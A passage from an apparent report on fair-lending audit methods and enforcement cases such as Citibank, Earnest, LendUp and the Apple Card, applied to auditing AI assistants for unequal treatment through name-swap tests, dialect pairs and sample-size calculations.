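Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans live in the applicant's neighborhood. The analyst multiplies the two figures for each group: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. When calculating approval rates, the analyst counts the applicant as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one.

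Such estimates are too uncertain to support a claim about one person, but they can reveal a pattern among thousands. Random errors put some people in the wrong group, which makes the gap between groups look smaller. Errors can also exaggerate the gap. For example, if a lender refuses people from a poor neighborhood more often whatever their race, using addresses to help estimate race will make some of those refusals look like an effect of race.

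A company that runs an assistant could make the same estimates about its users, but that would create sensitive data that many of them never provided. It is better to ask volunteers for their demographic details or to use synthetic users, whose traits the auditor already knows.

### Paired testers

Some discrimination happens before anyone applies. A loan officer may offer one caller an appointment and tell another to look at the website. To detect this, an organization sends two testers with similar finances to ask about the same loan. Testers usually stop before formally applying, because false statements on a loan application can be a crime.

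Suppose 100 pairs of testers, each with one white and one Black tester, visit a bank. The bank treats both testers alike in 80 pairs, gives the white tester better service in 15, and gives the Black tester better service in 5. Only the 20 unequal pairs provide evidence about which group has an advantage. If neither group had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

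A company may avoid such tests because the results could become evidence against it. Congress amended ECOA in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves and correct what they find.

### Inputs that stand in for a trait

A model that never receives a person's race can still use inputs that reveal it, called proxies. The PYMNTS report on the Federal Reserve's November 2026 warning gives rent and employment records as examples of possible proxies.

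An analyst can look for proxies by trying to predict the protected trait from the model's inputs. The analyst should test combinations as well as single inputs, because a postcode and a first name may reveal more together than either alone. A proxy can also be a good predictor of default, so an analyst who finds one should check how much it improves the model's predictions and whether another input would work as well.

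According to the CFPB, the auto lenders whose notices examiners criticized in January 2025 also had no process for adequately reviewing inputs for discrimination before putting them in a model. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much. They also lacked clear business reasons for using the inputs they had themselves identified as most predictive of protected traits. Examiners told them to check how each input related to creditworthiness and whether it could be a proxy for a protected trait.

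### Searching for a fairer model

In a 2022 study with technology companies that sell tools to lenders, Blattner and colleagues found that removing the inputs that contributed most to the gap did not significantly reduce disparities and made the models considerably less accurate. This is likely because credit data contains many related inputs, so a model can use others in place of the ones the lender removes.

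Automated searches worked better. In one method, the researchers changed what the model tries to achieve during training:

training goal = accuracy − λ × gap between groups

When λ is 0, training optimizes only accuracy. Raising λ narrows the gap but lowers accuracy somewhat. Training the model with several values of λ gives a range of trade-offs to choose from, as in this invented example. Accuracy here means how often the model rates a person who defaulted as riskier than one who did not.

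| λ | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 12 points |
| 1 | 85.9% | 8 points |
| 5 | 85.1% | 5 points |
| 20 | 81.0% | 2 points |

A lender would lose almost nothing by moving from the first row to the second, so it would struggle to justify staying with the first. Choosing between the second and third requires judgment.

A second method in the study also used data about protected groups during training. A third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using that data in training, and a separate compliance team could then compare the resulting models for accuracy and fairness. The automated methods still worked on new data with a different mix of applicants, but the best one depended on the type of model and the measure of disparity.

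### What examiners found at credit card lenders

Bank examiners have used similar methods on lenders' own models. In January 2025, the CFPB reported on examinations of credit card lenders, some of which used machine learning to decide who got a card and at what price. Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants, and some of the scoring models contributed to the gaps.

The examiners then built alternative models with free, open-source software. They kept each lender's credit strategy, type of algorithm and outside settings, so no improvement could come from changing the lender's business. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a potential alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original. The lenders had not searched adequately for such models.

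Examiners directed the lenders to:

- test their models for gaps between protected groups
- write down the business need that a model with a gap serves, and the standard for judging whether the model meets it
- search for alternatives with methods suited to the model's complexity
- record how each alternative affects accuracy and why they chose the model they use

The lenders had begun to carry out these instructions when the CFPB published its findings.

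The CFPB did not name the lenders or publish numbers, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were. The examiners did not claim that their alternatives were ready for use. But the findings match those of Blattner and colleagues and are good evidence that a lender should not assume its most accurate model is also the fairest one available at that accuracy. An assistant company could copy the list of instructions almost word for word.

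### The dispute over disparate impact

The examiners' demand for alternatives rested on the effects test, which federal regulators had accepted for decades. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA cited that case and said courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Federal Reserve, then responsible for Regulation B, wrote the test into it in 1977.

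In April 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Its rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), relies mainly on the wording of the statute. Employment and housing laws forbid actions that "otherwise adversely affect" workers or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, phrases that refer to results. ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of race and other traits. The Bureau concluded that this wording covers only disparate treatment, and that a committee report cannot add to what Congress enacted.

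Critics replied that Griggs itself used the phrase "on the basis of". They also cited the Fair Housing Act's section on home lending, which has no phrase about results either. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this section nonetheless covers disparate impact. The Bureau answered that the section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate impact claims existed, and that ECOA has no equivalent.

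Courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis of the statute's text, and two have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

The two sides also disagree about what the test does in practice. The Bureau fears that, to avoid liability, lenders will consider race when designing their policies, which would itself be unfair and possibly unconstitutional. Industry supporters added that the test discourages new products and that examiners had applied it inconsistently. Opponents answered that the proposal gave no examples of lenders considering race to avoid liability. They also argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when a machine-learning model makes the decision. A majority of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

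How a lender searches for alternative models partly determines whether it has to consider race. It can add the gap between groups to the training goal, which uses data about protected groups to shape the model, or it can compare finished models and use that data only to choose between them. Someone who shares the Bureau's concern could still object to the second method, but less strongly.

The new interpretation still covers neutral factors that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a protected group. The Bureau cited this protection in its reply on AI models, and added that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and limit the use of AI to expand access to credit. However, a machine-learning model can use a proxy that nobody intended. The new wording does not clearly address a lender that keeps using a model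 after discovering such a proxy.

Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying that the necessary guidance would probably be too detailed for a regulation.

### Lawsuits, other agencies and the states

Opponents of the revised Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) rule have sued twice. Two nonprofits and two companies filed the first case in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The companies sell statistical analysis and software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

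On October 29, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit in a federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' account. The suit challenges the removal of the effects test, narrower rules on discouraging people from applying, and new limits on credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Litigation over the rule was still going on when this case began, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

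Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the CFPB, following a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability:

- The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in examinations and enforcement before its rule took effect, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes. It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.
- The Federal Trade Commission had ended its own enforcement by August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
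- The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation.

The housing proposal would not change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage borrowers can still bring such claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), which supports the change, the new rule matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans. The card lenders in the January 2025 findings are therefore in the part of the market where federal protection has shrunk most.

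States can still apply their own laws. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which opposes the change, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and in May 2026 Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. A national lender therefore still has good reason to test for disparate impact.

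The legal dispute is about when a company should be liable for a gap, not what an assistant company should measure. A company can look for gaps whichever side wins, and it needs tests for both kinds of problem. For example, the memory of Lita, a companion chatbot, failed because Japanese has no spaces between words. Such a chatbot doesn't use a protected trait to treat anyone worse, but if a company offered the same software in several languages, its Japanese users would still get worse service.

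### Swapping names

An auditor can test an assistant for disparate treatment by sending the same request from synthetic users who differ in one trait. Auditors often change the trait by changing the user's name.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) is an early example. The researchers kept the user's first message the same, varied the name stored for the user, and collected several answers to each combination. They then compared the answers for quality, harmful stereotypes, and other differences.

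The study acknowledges that name swaps miss differences between groups in writing style and choice of topic. Names are also imprecise, because a model may associate one name with a gender, race, religion and age to different degrees. The study is now useful mainly for its design, because companies have replaced the models and memory systems it tested.

The 2026 salary experiment by Born and colleagues is stronger in two ways. Its main outcome is a number, so nobody has to judge which answer is better, and it used 20,000 queries per model. Fewer queries would have been enough to detect the gaps between men and women. The largest standardized difference, 0.56, takes about 50 answers per group to detect reliably, and the smallest, 0.14, about 800. But the experiment put the names and pronouns in the requests. An auditor of a personalized assistant should also run the test with the name stored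 only in memory, because the assistant may treat a stored name differently from one in the request.

A good name test needs many names per group, since a single name may also suggest a social class. It also needs to compare names within the same group. If replacing Emily with Sarah changes the answers as much as replacing Emily with Michael, the auditor has no evidence that gender is the cause. The Citibank case shows that surnames have also influenced human staff in lending.

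Once the auditor finds a gap, removing single memories can help locate its source.

### Changing the writing style

An assistant can guess a user's traits from how they write, even without their name or any memory of them. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* reports that models' answers, including medical advice, varied with the user's identity.

To test for this, an auditor can write each request in two dialects. One user might write, "My chest has been hurting since yesterday. Should I be worried?" and another, "My chest been hurting since yesterday. Should I worry?" The symptoms and the question are the same, so the assistant should recommend urgent care equally often for both versions. Native speakers of each dialect should check the pairs, because small wording changes can alter the meaning. A clumsy imitation would also test the assistant on language that nobody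 uses.

If the second user gets worse advice, the assistant may have inferred something about them, or it may interpret the dialect less accurately. The auditor can add a third version in standard English that states the user's background. If this version also lowers the rate of urgent-care advice, an inference about the group is the more likely cause. If it doesn't, the company should first check how accurately the model interprets the dialect. The company has to fix both problems, because the user needs the right advice in either case.

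Synthetic pairs hold the request constant, but real groups also ask about different things. If the assistant answers questions about farm subsidies poorly, farmers get worse service even if it answers the same question equally well for everyone. The auditor should also sample real conversations from volunteers who have stated their background, and compare how often each group gets a complete and correct answer.

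### How many conversations a test needs

If an assistant refuses 5% of medical questions from one group and 7% from another, a small test would probably miss the difference. But if a million people in the second group each asked one such question, the assistant would refuse 20,000 more of them than it would at the first group's rate.

The auditor first chooses two error rates. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of two groups with no real difference will wrongly report one 5% of the time. At 80% power, the test will find a real gap of the stated size 80% of the time and miss it 20% of the time. The number of conversations needed in each group is:

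n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For rates of 5% and 7%, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The auditor therefore needs about 4,400 conversations in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

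| Refusal rates | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 5% and 7% | About 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | About 8,100 |

With only 200 conversations per group, a 2-point gap would have a margin of error of almost 5 points. A company could run a test that size and truthfully report no significant difference. An auditor should ask how small a gap the test could have detected.

Most audits compare more than two groups, so auditors also have to allow for false alarms. Ten comparisons on each of five subjects make 50 tests. Besides repeating any surprising result, the auditor can divide the 5% significance level by 50 and run each test at 0.1%. This raises the required sample from 2,200 to about 4,800 conversations per group.

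The conversations should also cover many different questions. Running 22 questions 100 times each gives 2,200 conversations, but the auditor learns little about any other question. Running 440 questions five times each would be better. Both groups should get the same questions, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a difference in treatment.

### Choosing between versions of an assistant

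After finding a gap, a company can search for a fairer version of its assistant, as the card lenders had to. It can change the system prompt, the rules for selecting memories or the model itself, and measure each version's accuracy and gap. Deleting only the user's gender from memory may fail because the user's name, pronouns and past chat topics may still reveal it. Dropping inputs failed in the 2022 study for the same reason.

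Suppose the current version answers 91% of benefits questions correctly for one group and 84% for another. One new system prompt raises the second group to 89% and leaves the first at 91%, while another gives 84% for both. The second prompt closes the gap only by making answers worse for the first group. The company should choose the first prompt and keep working on the remaining gap. It should then confirm the result on fresh questions, since the best of 20 versions may have scored well partly by luck.

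A company should also avoid trying to close a gap between groups by adding the user's race or sex to the prompt with instructions to compensate. That would make the answer depend even more on the trait, and the company might have the wrong race or sex for the user.

### When users want different answers

Lenders rarely have a good reason to treat people differently by race or sex, but assistants often have a reason to adapt to such traits. A Muslim user may want halal recipes, a pregnant user needs different advice about medicines, and someone who writes in Spanish usually wants an answer in Spanish. Giving everyone identical answers would serve many users badly.

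The auditor can first check whether the trait is relevant to the request. Pregnancy is relevant to a question about ibuprofen but not to one about salary. It also matters whether the user stated the trait or the assistant guessed it. If a trait is relevant but uncertain, the assistant can ask the user about it. Some women will care more about parental leave than about stock options, but what women prefer on average is a poor reason to rank one woman's priorities for her.

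When a trait is relevant, the auditor should separate the parts of an answer that may vary from those that should stay the same. An explanation of a mortgage for a 75-year-old might reasonably use examples about retirement. It should still give the same correct interest calculation and risks as answers to other users, and the same range of suitable loans unless age affects which loans are suitable. Reviewers can check these items against a list without knowing which user received which answer.

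Users can judge much of the rest. Suppose the assistant gives older people shorter explanations of new technology. The auditor shows 200 older volunteers both the short version and the version that younger users get, in random order and without labels. If 130 of them (65%, with a margin of error of about 7 points) prefer the longer version, the company should stop shortening these explanations by default. The other 70 can still ask for the short version.

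An auditor can't rely on users' preferences alone, because users can't tell when an answer leaves out information they have never seen. For questions about salaries, medical risks and eligibility for benefits, the auditor should check that both groups get equally accurate information before asking which answer they prefer.

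## What regulators caught and how they found it

A false reason in a letter, or a gap between two groups of customers, can go unnoticed for years unless someone with access to the company's records looks for it. Between 2021 and 2025, regulators finished investigating LendUp, Citibank, Earnest and the bank behind the Apple Card. The first three paid penalties. New York's regulator found no unlawful discrimination by the fourth but criticized how it had dealt with its customers.

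### LendUp

LendUp, an online lender, told customers that repaying on time and taking free courses would move them up the "LendUp Ladder" to larger loans and lower rates. In 2016, the CFPB ordered the company to stop misrepresenting the benefits of repeat borrowing. In September 2021, the CFPB sued LendUp, alleging that tens of thousands of customers had climbed the ladder without getting the promised terms.

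In the lawsuit, the CFPB also alleged that LendUp missed the 30-day deadline for sending credit notices to more than 7,400 applicants and sent more than 71,800 notices that misstated its main reasons for refusing a loan. The CFPB's announcement of the settlement does not explain what was wrong with the reasons or how investigators found out. They must have compared the notices with LendUp's records of its decisions, because they could not have counted the inaccurate reasons from the notices alone.

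LendUp neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement, the CFPB's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2021), permanently bars it from lending. The court set redress at $40.5 million but suspended it because LendUp could not pay, and set the penalty at $100,000 for the same reason. Even if the whole penalty were for the inaccurate notices, it would come to about $1.40 per notice.

The $40.5 million was for interest and fees customers had paid on ladder loans, so applicants who were refused and given a false reason had no share in it. LendUp also expected to dissolve, so nobody had to fix how it chose reasons.

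### Citibank

Citibank employees deliberately gave false reasons for refusing credit. From at least 2015 to 2021, employees who reviewed applications for store-branded credit cards by hand looked for surnames ending in -ian or -yan, especially if the applicant lived in or near Glendale, California. About 15% of Armenian Americans live in Glendale, according to the CFPB. The employees suspected these applicants would run up large bills and then leave the country. They refused many of the applicants, demanded extra proof of income from others, and blocked some accounts. The bank disciplined staff who failed to spot and refuse such applicants.

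The employees then needed reasons to put in the letters. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) quotes a 2016 message in which an employee who had refused an applicant asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague offered several, and one second later the first employee chose "possible credit abuse." In 2018, another employee asked managers how to document refusals, because the bank could not tell customers that the reason was Glendale.

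Supervisors and trainers had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, so these messages exist only because some staff were careless. Investigators also had evidence that did not depend on such lapses. They ran a regression, a statistical comparison of applicants with similar finances, on the bank's data from 2015 to 2021 and found that Citibank had refused people with the targeted surnames more often than similar applicants, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. The Bureau did not publish the size of the gap or state in the order what prompted the investigation.

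Citibank agreed to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to refused applicants, without admitting or denying the findings. Each recipient also had to get a letter saying that the Bureau had identified them as a target of discrimination based on Armenian national origin. The applicants refused earliest got this correction more than eight years after their refusal.

The order normally lasts five years. During that time, Citibank must:

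- monitor what its reviewers write and say about applications
- analyze their decisions for discrimination at least once a year
- look for the cause of any suspected discrimination within 60 days, and correct it
- report to the Bureau on such cases every quarter

The Bureau can also demand documents and sworn testimony, and can interview employees who agree to it.

### Earnest

Earnest makes and refinances student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement, describes how Earnest's denial letters allegedly came to give wrong reasons. Employees who denied an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored facts about an applicant's education, such as the rank of their school and the type of degree, but versions of the menu omitted some of these factors. When the true reason was missing, the employee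 picked another one.

Earnest later used a model to generate its reasons for refusing applications. Sometimes this model produced no specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application without being able to see the basis for its decision. Earnest denied all the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

The notices were one part of a larger case. Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their school's cohort default rate, the average rate at which its former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Until 2018, its staff could override the model without recording why, and might offer better terms to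 someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest then allegedly designed another model partly to copy those decisions.

Investigators drew on internal chats, policies and details of the models and menus. They also noticed when required records were missing. Earnest's policy required written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but its compliance officer had never received one. An auditor of an assistant can easily run the same check by asking for every document that the company's own policies require.

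Earnest paid $2.5 million, which the attorney general may use for consumers or for other public purposes. The settlement also contains unusually detailed terms. Earnest must:

- list every lending model with its training data, its settings, the dates it was in use and its fairness test results
- save each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, and the outcome
- keep records of lending decisions for four years
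- test for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff
- use interpretable models, and be able to check each reason on every individual notice
- let employees report concerns about biased algorithms without repercussions

The fifth term is the strictest. Federal examiners told auto lenders in 2025 to validate their procedures for selecting reasons, while Earnest must be able to validate the individual reasons as well. It must send annual reports to the state for at least three years, and the state can ask for raw data to check them.

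### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

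The New York State Department of Financial Services could examine Goldman's bank because the bank has a New York charter. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results, and found no policy of treating women differently.

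Goldman could also give the Department its reasons for every decision that people had complained about. A lender looks at each person's credit history, so spouses could get different terms, even though many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal ones. One spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards, while the other had a single card.

Like other adjusted comparisons, the regression cannot show whether women had a fair chance to build a good credit history. The Department acknowledged that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward. It did not publish the raw gap between men and women or the results of its regression.

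So the explanations existed, but the customers had not received them. The Department noted that federal law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of credit they grant. Goldman also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their credit limit. The Department linked these problems to pressure to launch the card by a set date and concluded that the bank could have reduced the confusion.

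The report announced no fine. By the time it appeared, Goldman had dropped the six-month wait, and the card's website listed the kinds of data Goldman used to make credit decisions. Goldman and Apple had also started a program that gives some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for getting approved. More than 70,000 people had enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had been accepted for a card.

Customer service remained a problem. In October 2024, the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman to pay $89 million over other failures. Michigan Public (2024) reported, for example, that many cardholders were charged interest on Apple devices when they had expected interest-free payments.

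Users of an assistant can start the same kind of dispute by comparing answers. Answers vary by chance, so two differing screenshots are even weaker evidence than two differing credit limits. But a company that cannot explain the difference will still look as if it is hiding something.

### How often examiners cite notice violations

Most violations never become public cases. In 2023, federal agencies cited 189 institutions for violating ECOA or Regulation B, according to the CFPB. In the same year, the CFPB, the FDIC and the FTC together brought four public fair lending actions. (The Justice Department reports its cases separately.)

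The Federal Reserve has published counts for the state-chartered banks it supervises. Collazo (2023), in *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, reports 402 violations in 211 examinations:

| Rule | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data on mortgage applications | 239 | 59.4% |
| Notifying applicants under Regulation B | 5 | 1.2% |
| Giving an FCRA notice | 5 | 1.2% |
| All other rules | 153 | 38.1% |

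Examiners find notice failures regularly, but not at most banks. Even if all ten notice violations came from different banks, examiners found one in fewer than 5% of examinations. Yet both rules tied for fifth place among the most-cited violations. Notice failures were among the top violations again in 2023, and the FCRA notice was one of the four most common problems between 2012 and 2020, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *A View from the Field*.

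Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Compliance Violations in 2023* (2024) describes mundane causes. Staff missed the 30-day deadline, or phoned the applicant and thought a letter was unnecessary. The banks' own audits failed to catch these mistakes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of a July 2025 webinar on common errors, held by two regional Federal Reserve Banks, lenders often gave inaccurate or vague reasons, such as "outside of risk tolerance." Many also left out the applicant's credit score because they wrongly believed they had to disclose it only if it was the main reason for the refusal.

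These counts probably understate how often lenders gave false reasons, because an examiner can spot a late notice by comparing two dates but has to reconstruct the decision to spot a false reason. At LendUp, the alleged inaccurate notices outnumbered the late ones by almost ten to one. That is only one lender, but it suggests that examiners may miss false reasons when they check mainly for deadlines and required wording. The Federal Reserve's figures also count violations rather than letters, and one violation could affect many applicants.

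### Crude faults and hidden ones

Most of the known failures were basic, such as a missed deadline or an incomplete list of possible explanations. These failures have little to do with the mathematics of explaining a model, and a competent reviewer could find either in an afternoon. An audit of an assistant should start with equally simple checks, such as whether the company's list of explanations includes every reason its software can act on.

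Crude faults can still do serious damage. If a menu of refusal reasons omits one, every applicant refused for that reason gets a false letter. Simple reviews of technical compliance have also uncovered substantive discrimination, according to the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* chapter of the FDIC's examination manual.

Citibank is an exception to the pattern because its staff knew the true reason and hid it. The stated reason, "possible credit abuse", looks ordinary, and no applicant could have discovered the truth from the letter. Investigators proved the case with messages and data from inside the bank. Internal records were also decisive in the Earnest case, and in New York they supported Goldman's denial that it had discriminated.

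Letters may still be useful to an investigator. An examiner who sorted Citibank's letters by surname might have noticed that those sent to one group cited "possible credit abuse" unusually often. It is also unclear whether internal records gave investigators their first lead, since neither the Citibank order nor the Earnest settlement explains how the case began. Public cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample, and examiners may have settled others privately after finding an odd letter.

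The Citibank case shows why an auditor needs both messages and statistics. Messages can reveal intent, but staff can learn to stop writing things down. Statistics are still useful if that happens, although they cannot show what anyone was thinking. At a company that makes AI assistants, the useful messages would be ones where employees discuss a known gap, choose which explanation to display, or decide to launch anyway.

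### Who finds violations

Examiners have the best access because they can inspect a lender's policies, data and individual files even when nobody has accused it of anything. However, they cover only the companies they supervise, they publish few details, and their priorities change with the government.

Complaints cost regulators little and can arrive within days of a product's launch, but the people who complain are often not the worst off. New York's regulator found that the first people to complain about the Apple Card generally had no trouble getting credit elsewhere. Most complained because earlier applications had led them to expect better. Someone who is used to refusals or receives a believable false reason may see nothing to report.

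Private lawsuits can go ahead without a regulator's interest, but they can take many years. A jury found that Emigrant, a New York bank, and its mortgage company had for years targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods with predatory mortgages. On appeal, the parties were still arguing about whether the borrowers had sued in time and whether some had signed away their claims. People who do not know that a company treated them differently can easily miss the deadline to sue.

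State attorneys general can demand internal records and can act alone, as Massachusetts did, or with a federal agency. In 2023, Wisconsin and the FTC jointly accused Rhinelander, a group of car dealerships, of charging American Indian customers more for financing. The current owners and the general manager agreed to pay $1 million in refunds and to limit the interest the dealer adds to a loan. The former owners agreed to pay $100,000 and wind down their businesses. However, a state usually protects only its own residents and may have few staff who can analyze a model.

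### Federal enforcement since 2025

In 2024, the CFPB resolved three public fair lending cases and referred four matters to the Justice Department, according to JD Supra's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight*. The Bureau's leadership had changed by the time it published those figures. The Bureau announced in its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that it had closed the parts of its open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact. It also ended related enforcement orders (Orrick, 2026).

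During the first Trump administration, the Bureau accused Townstone, a Chicago mortgage lender, of discouraging Black borrowers through remarks on the company's radio show and podcast. The Bureau won a settlement, but in March 2025 it and Townstone jointly asked the court to cancel it, as Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports. In the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report, October 2024*, the acting director accused the previous leadership of "abuses and overreach."

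The CFPB still conducts examinations under ECOA, but in its July 2026 procedures it tells examiners to skip the steps on disparate impact (CFPB, 2026). The duty to send accurate notices is unchanged, so the Bureau could still bring the claims about LendUp's letters and Citibank's surnames. It would no longer bring the claim about Earnest's use of school default rates. It is also less likely to bring the one about green cards, because in January 2026 it withdrew a joint statement with the Justice Department on immigration status (Saul, Arethusa and Sans, 2026, *Takeaways From CFPB's Retreat On Immigrant Fair Lending*).

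Massachusetts settled with Earnest during this retreat, relying on its own consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

### Who could investigate an assistant

No US agency routinely examines AI assistants as bank examiners do lenders. Several bodies could do part of the job:

| Investigator | Access | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | A rule that users must get reasons or equal treatment |
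| European data protection authorities | Personal data, company premises and equipment | Authority over harms unrelated to personal data |
| State attorneys general | Internal records and messages | A duty on the company to have kept the records |
| Auditors hired by the company | Whatever the contract allows | Power to compel answers or impose penalties |
| Auditors without a contract | Synthetic users and data that volunteers share | Logs, system prompts and experiment records |

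The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's sale, fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. But most of the rules concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. Consistently treating one group worse might count as such a risk if it threatened fundamental rights, but a false explanation to one user would not. Access to the model also doesn't include much of what makes an assistant personal, such as its stored memories.

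Data protection authorities are better placed to examine those memories. Under the GDPR, they can demand any personal data they need for an investigation and order a company to correct or delete it. But like researchers with donated data, they would struggle to link a memory to a particular answer.

State consumer protection law has the widest scope. The Massachusetts statute, for example, covers any trade or commerce. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest acted unfairly or deceptively by using models without taking reasonable steps against discrimination. The attorney general argued in part that Earnest had advertised its technology, so customers could expect it to have proper safeguards. A state could make a similar argument against a company that promotes its assistant as fair, or that displays false reasons for its answers. Earnest denied the allegations and settled before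 any court ruled on them, so the theory is untested.

Auditors can see as much as a regulator if the company lets them. Under its settlement, Earnest may hire an outside reviewer but remains responsible for the result, and it must tell the state who the reviewer is and what the contract covers. A company that makes AI assistants could publish the same information so that readers of an audit know which records the auditor saw.

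Suppose a woman posts that an assistant told her to see an adviser about stock options, while her husband got a full explanation. An auditor with synthetic users could find out within days whether the assistant generally treats women this way, but not what happened to this couple. A state attorney general could demand the couple's records and the company's internal messages, if the company still had them. The European Commission could test the model, but it would need to connect the complaint to a duty in the AI Act. New York's regulator could answer both the general and the individual questions about the Apple Card because Goldman had kept data on nearly 400,000 applicants and had to hand it over.
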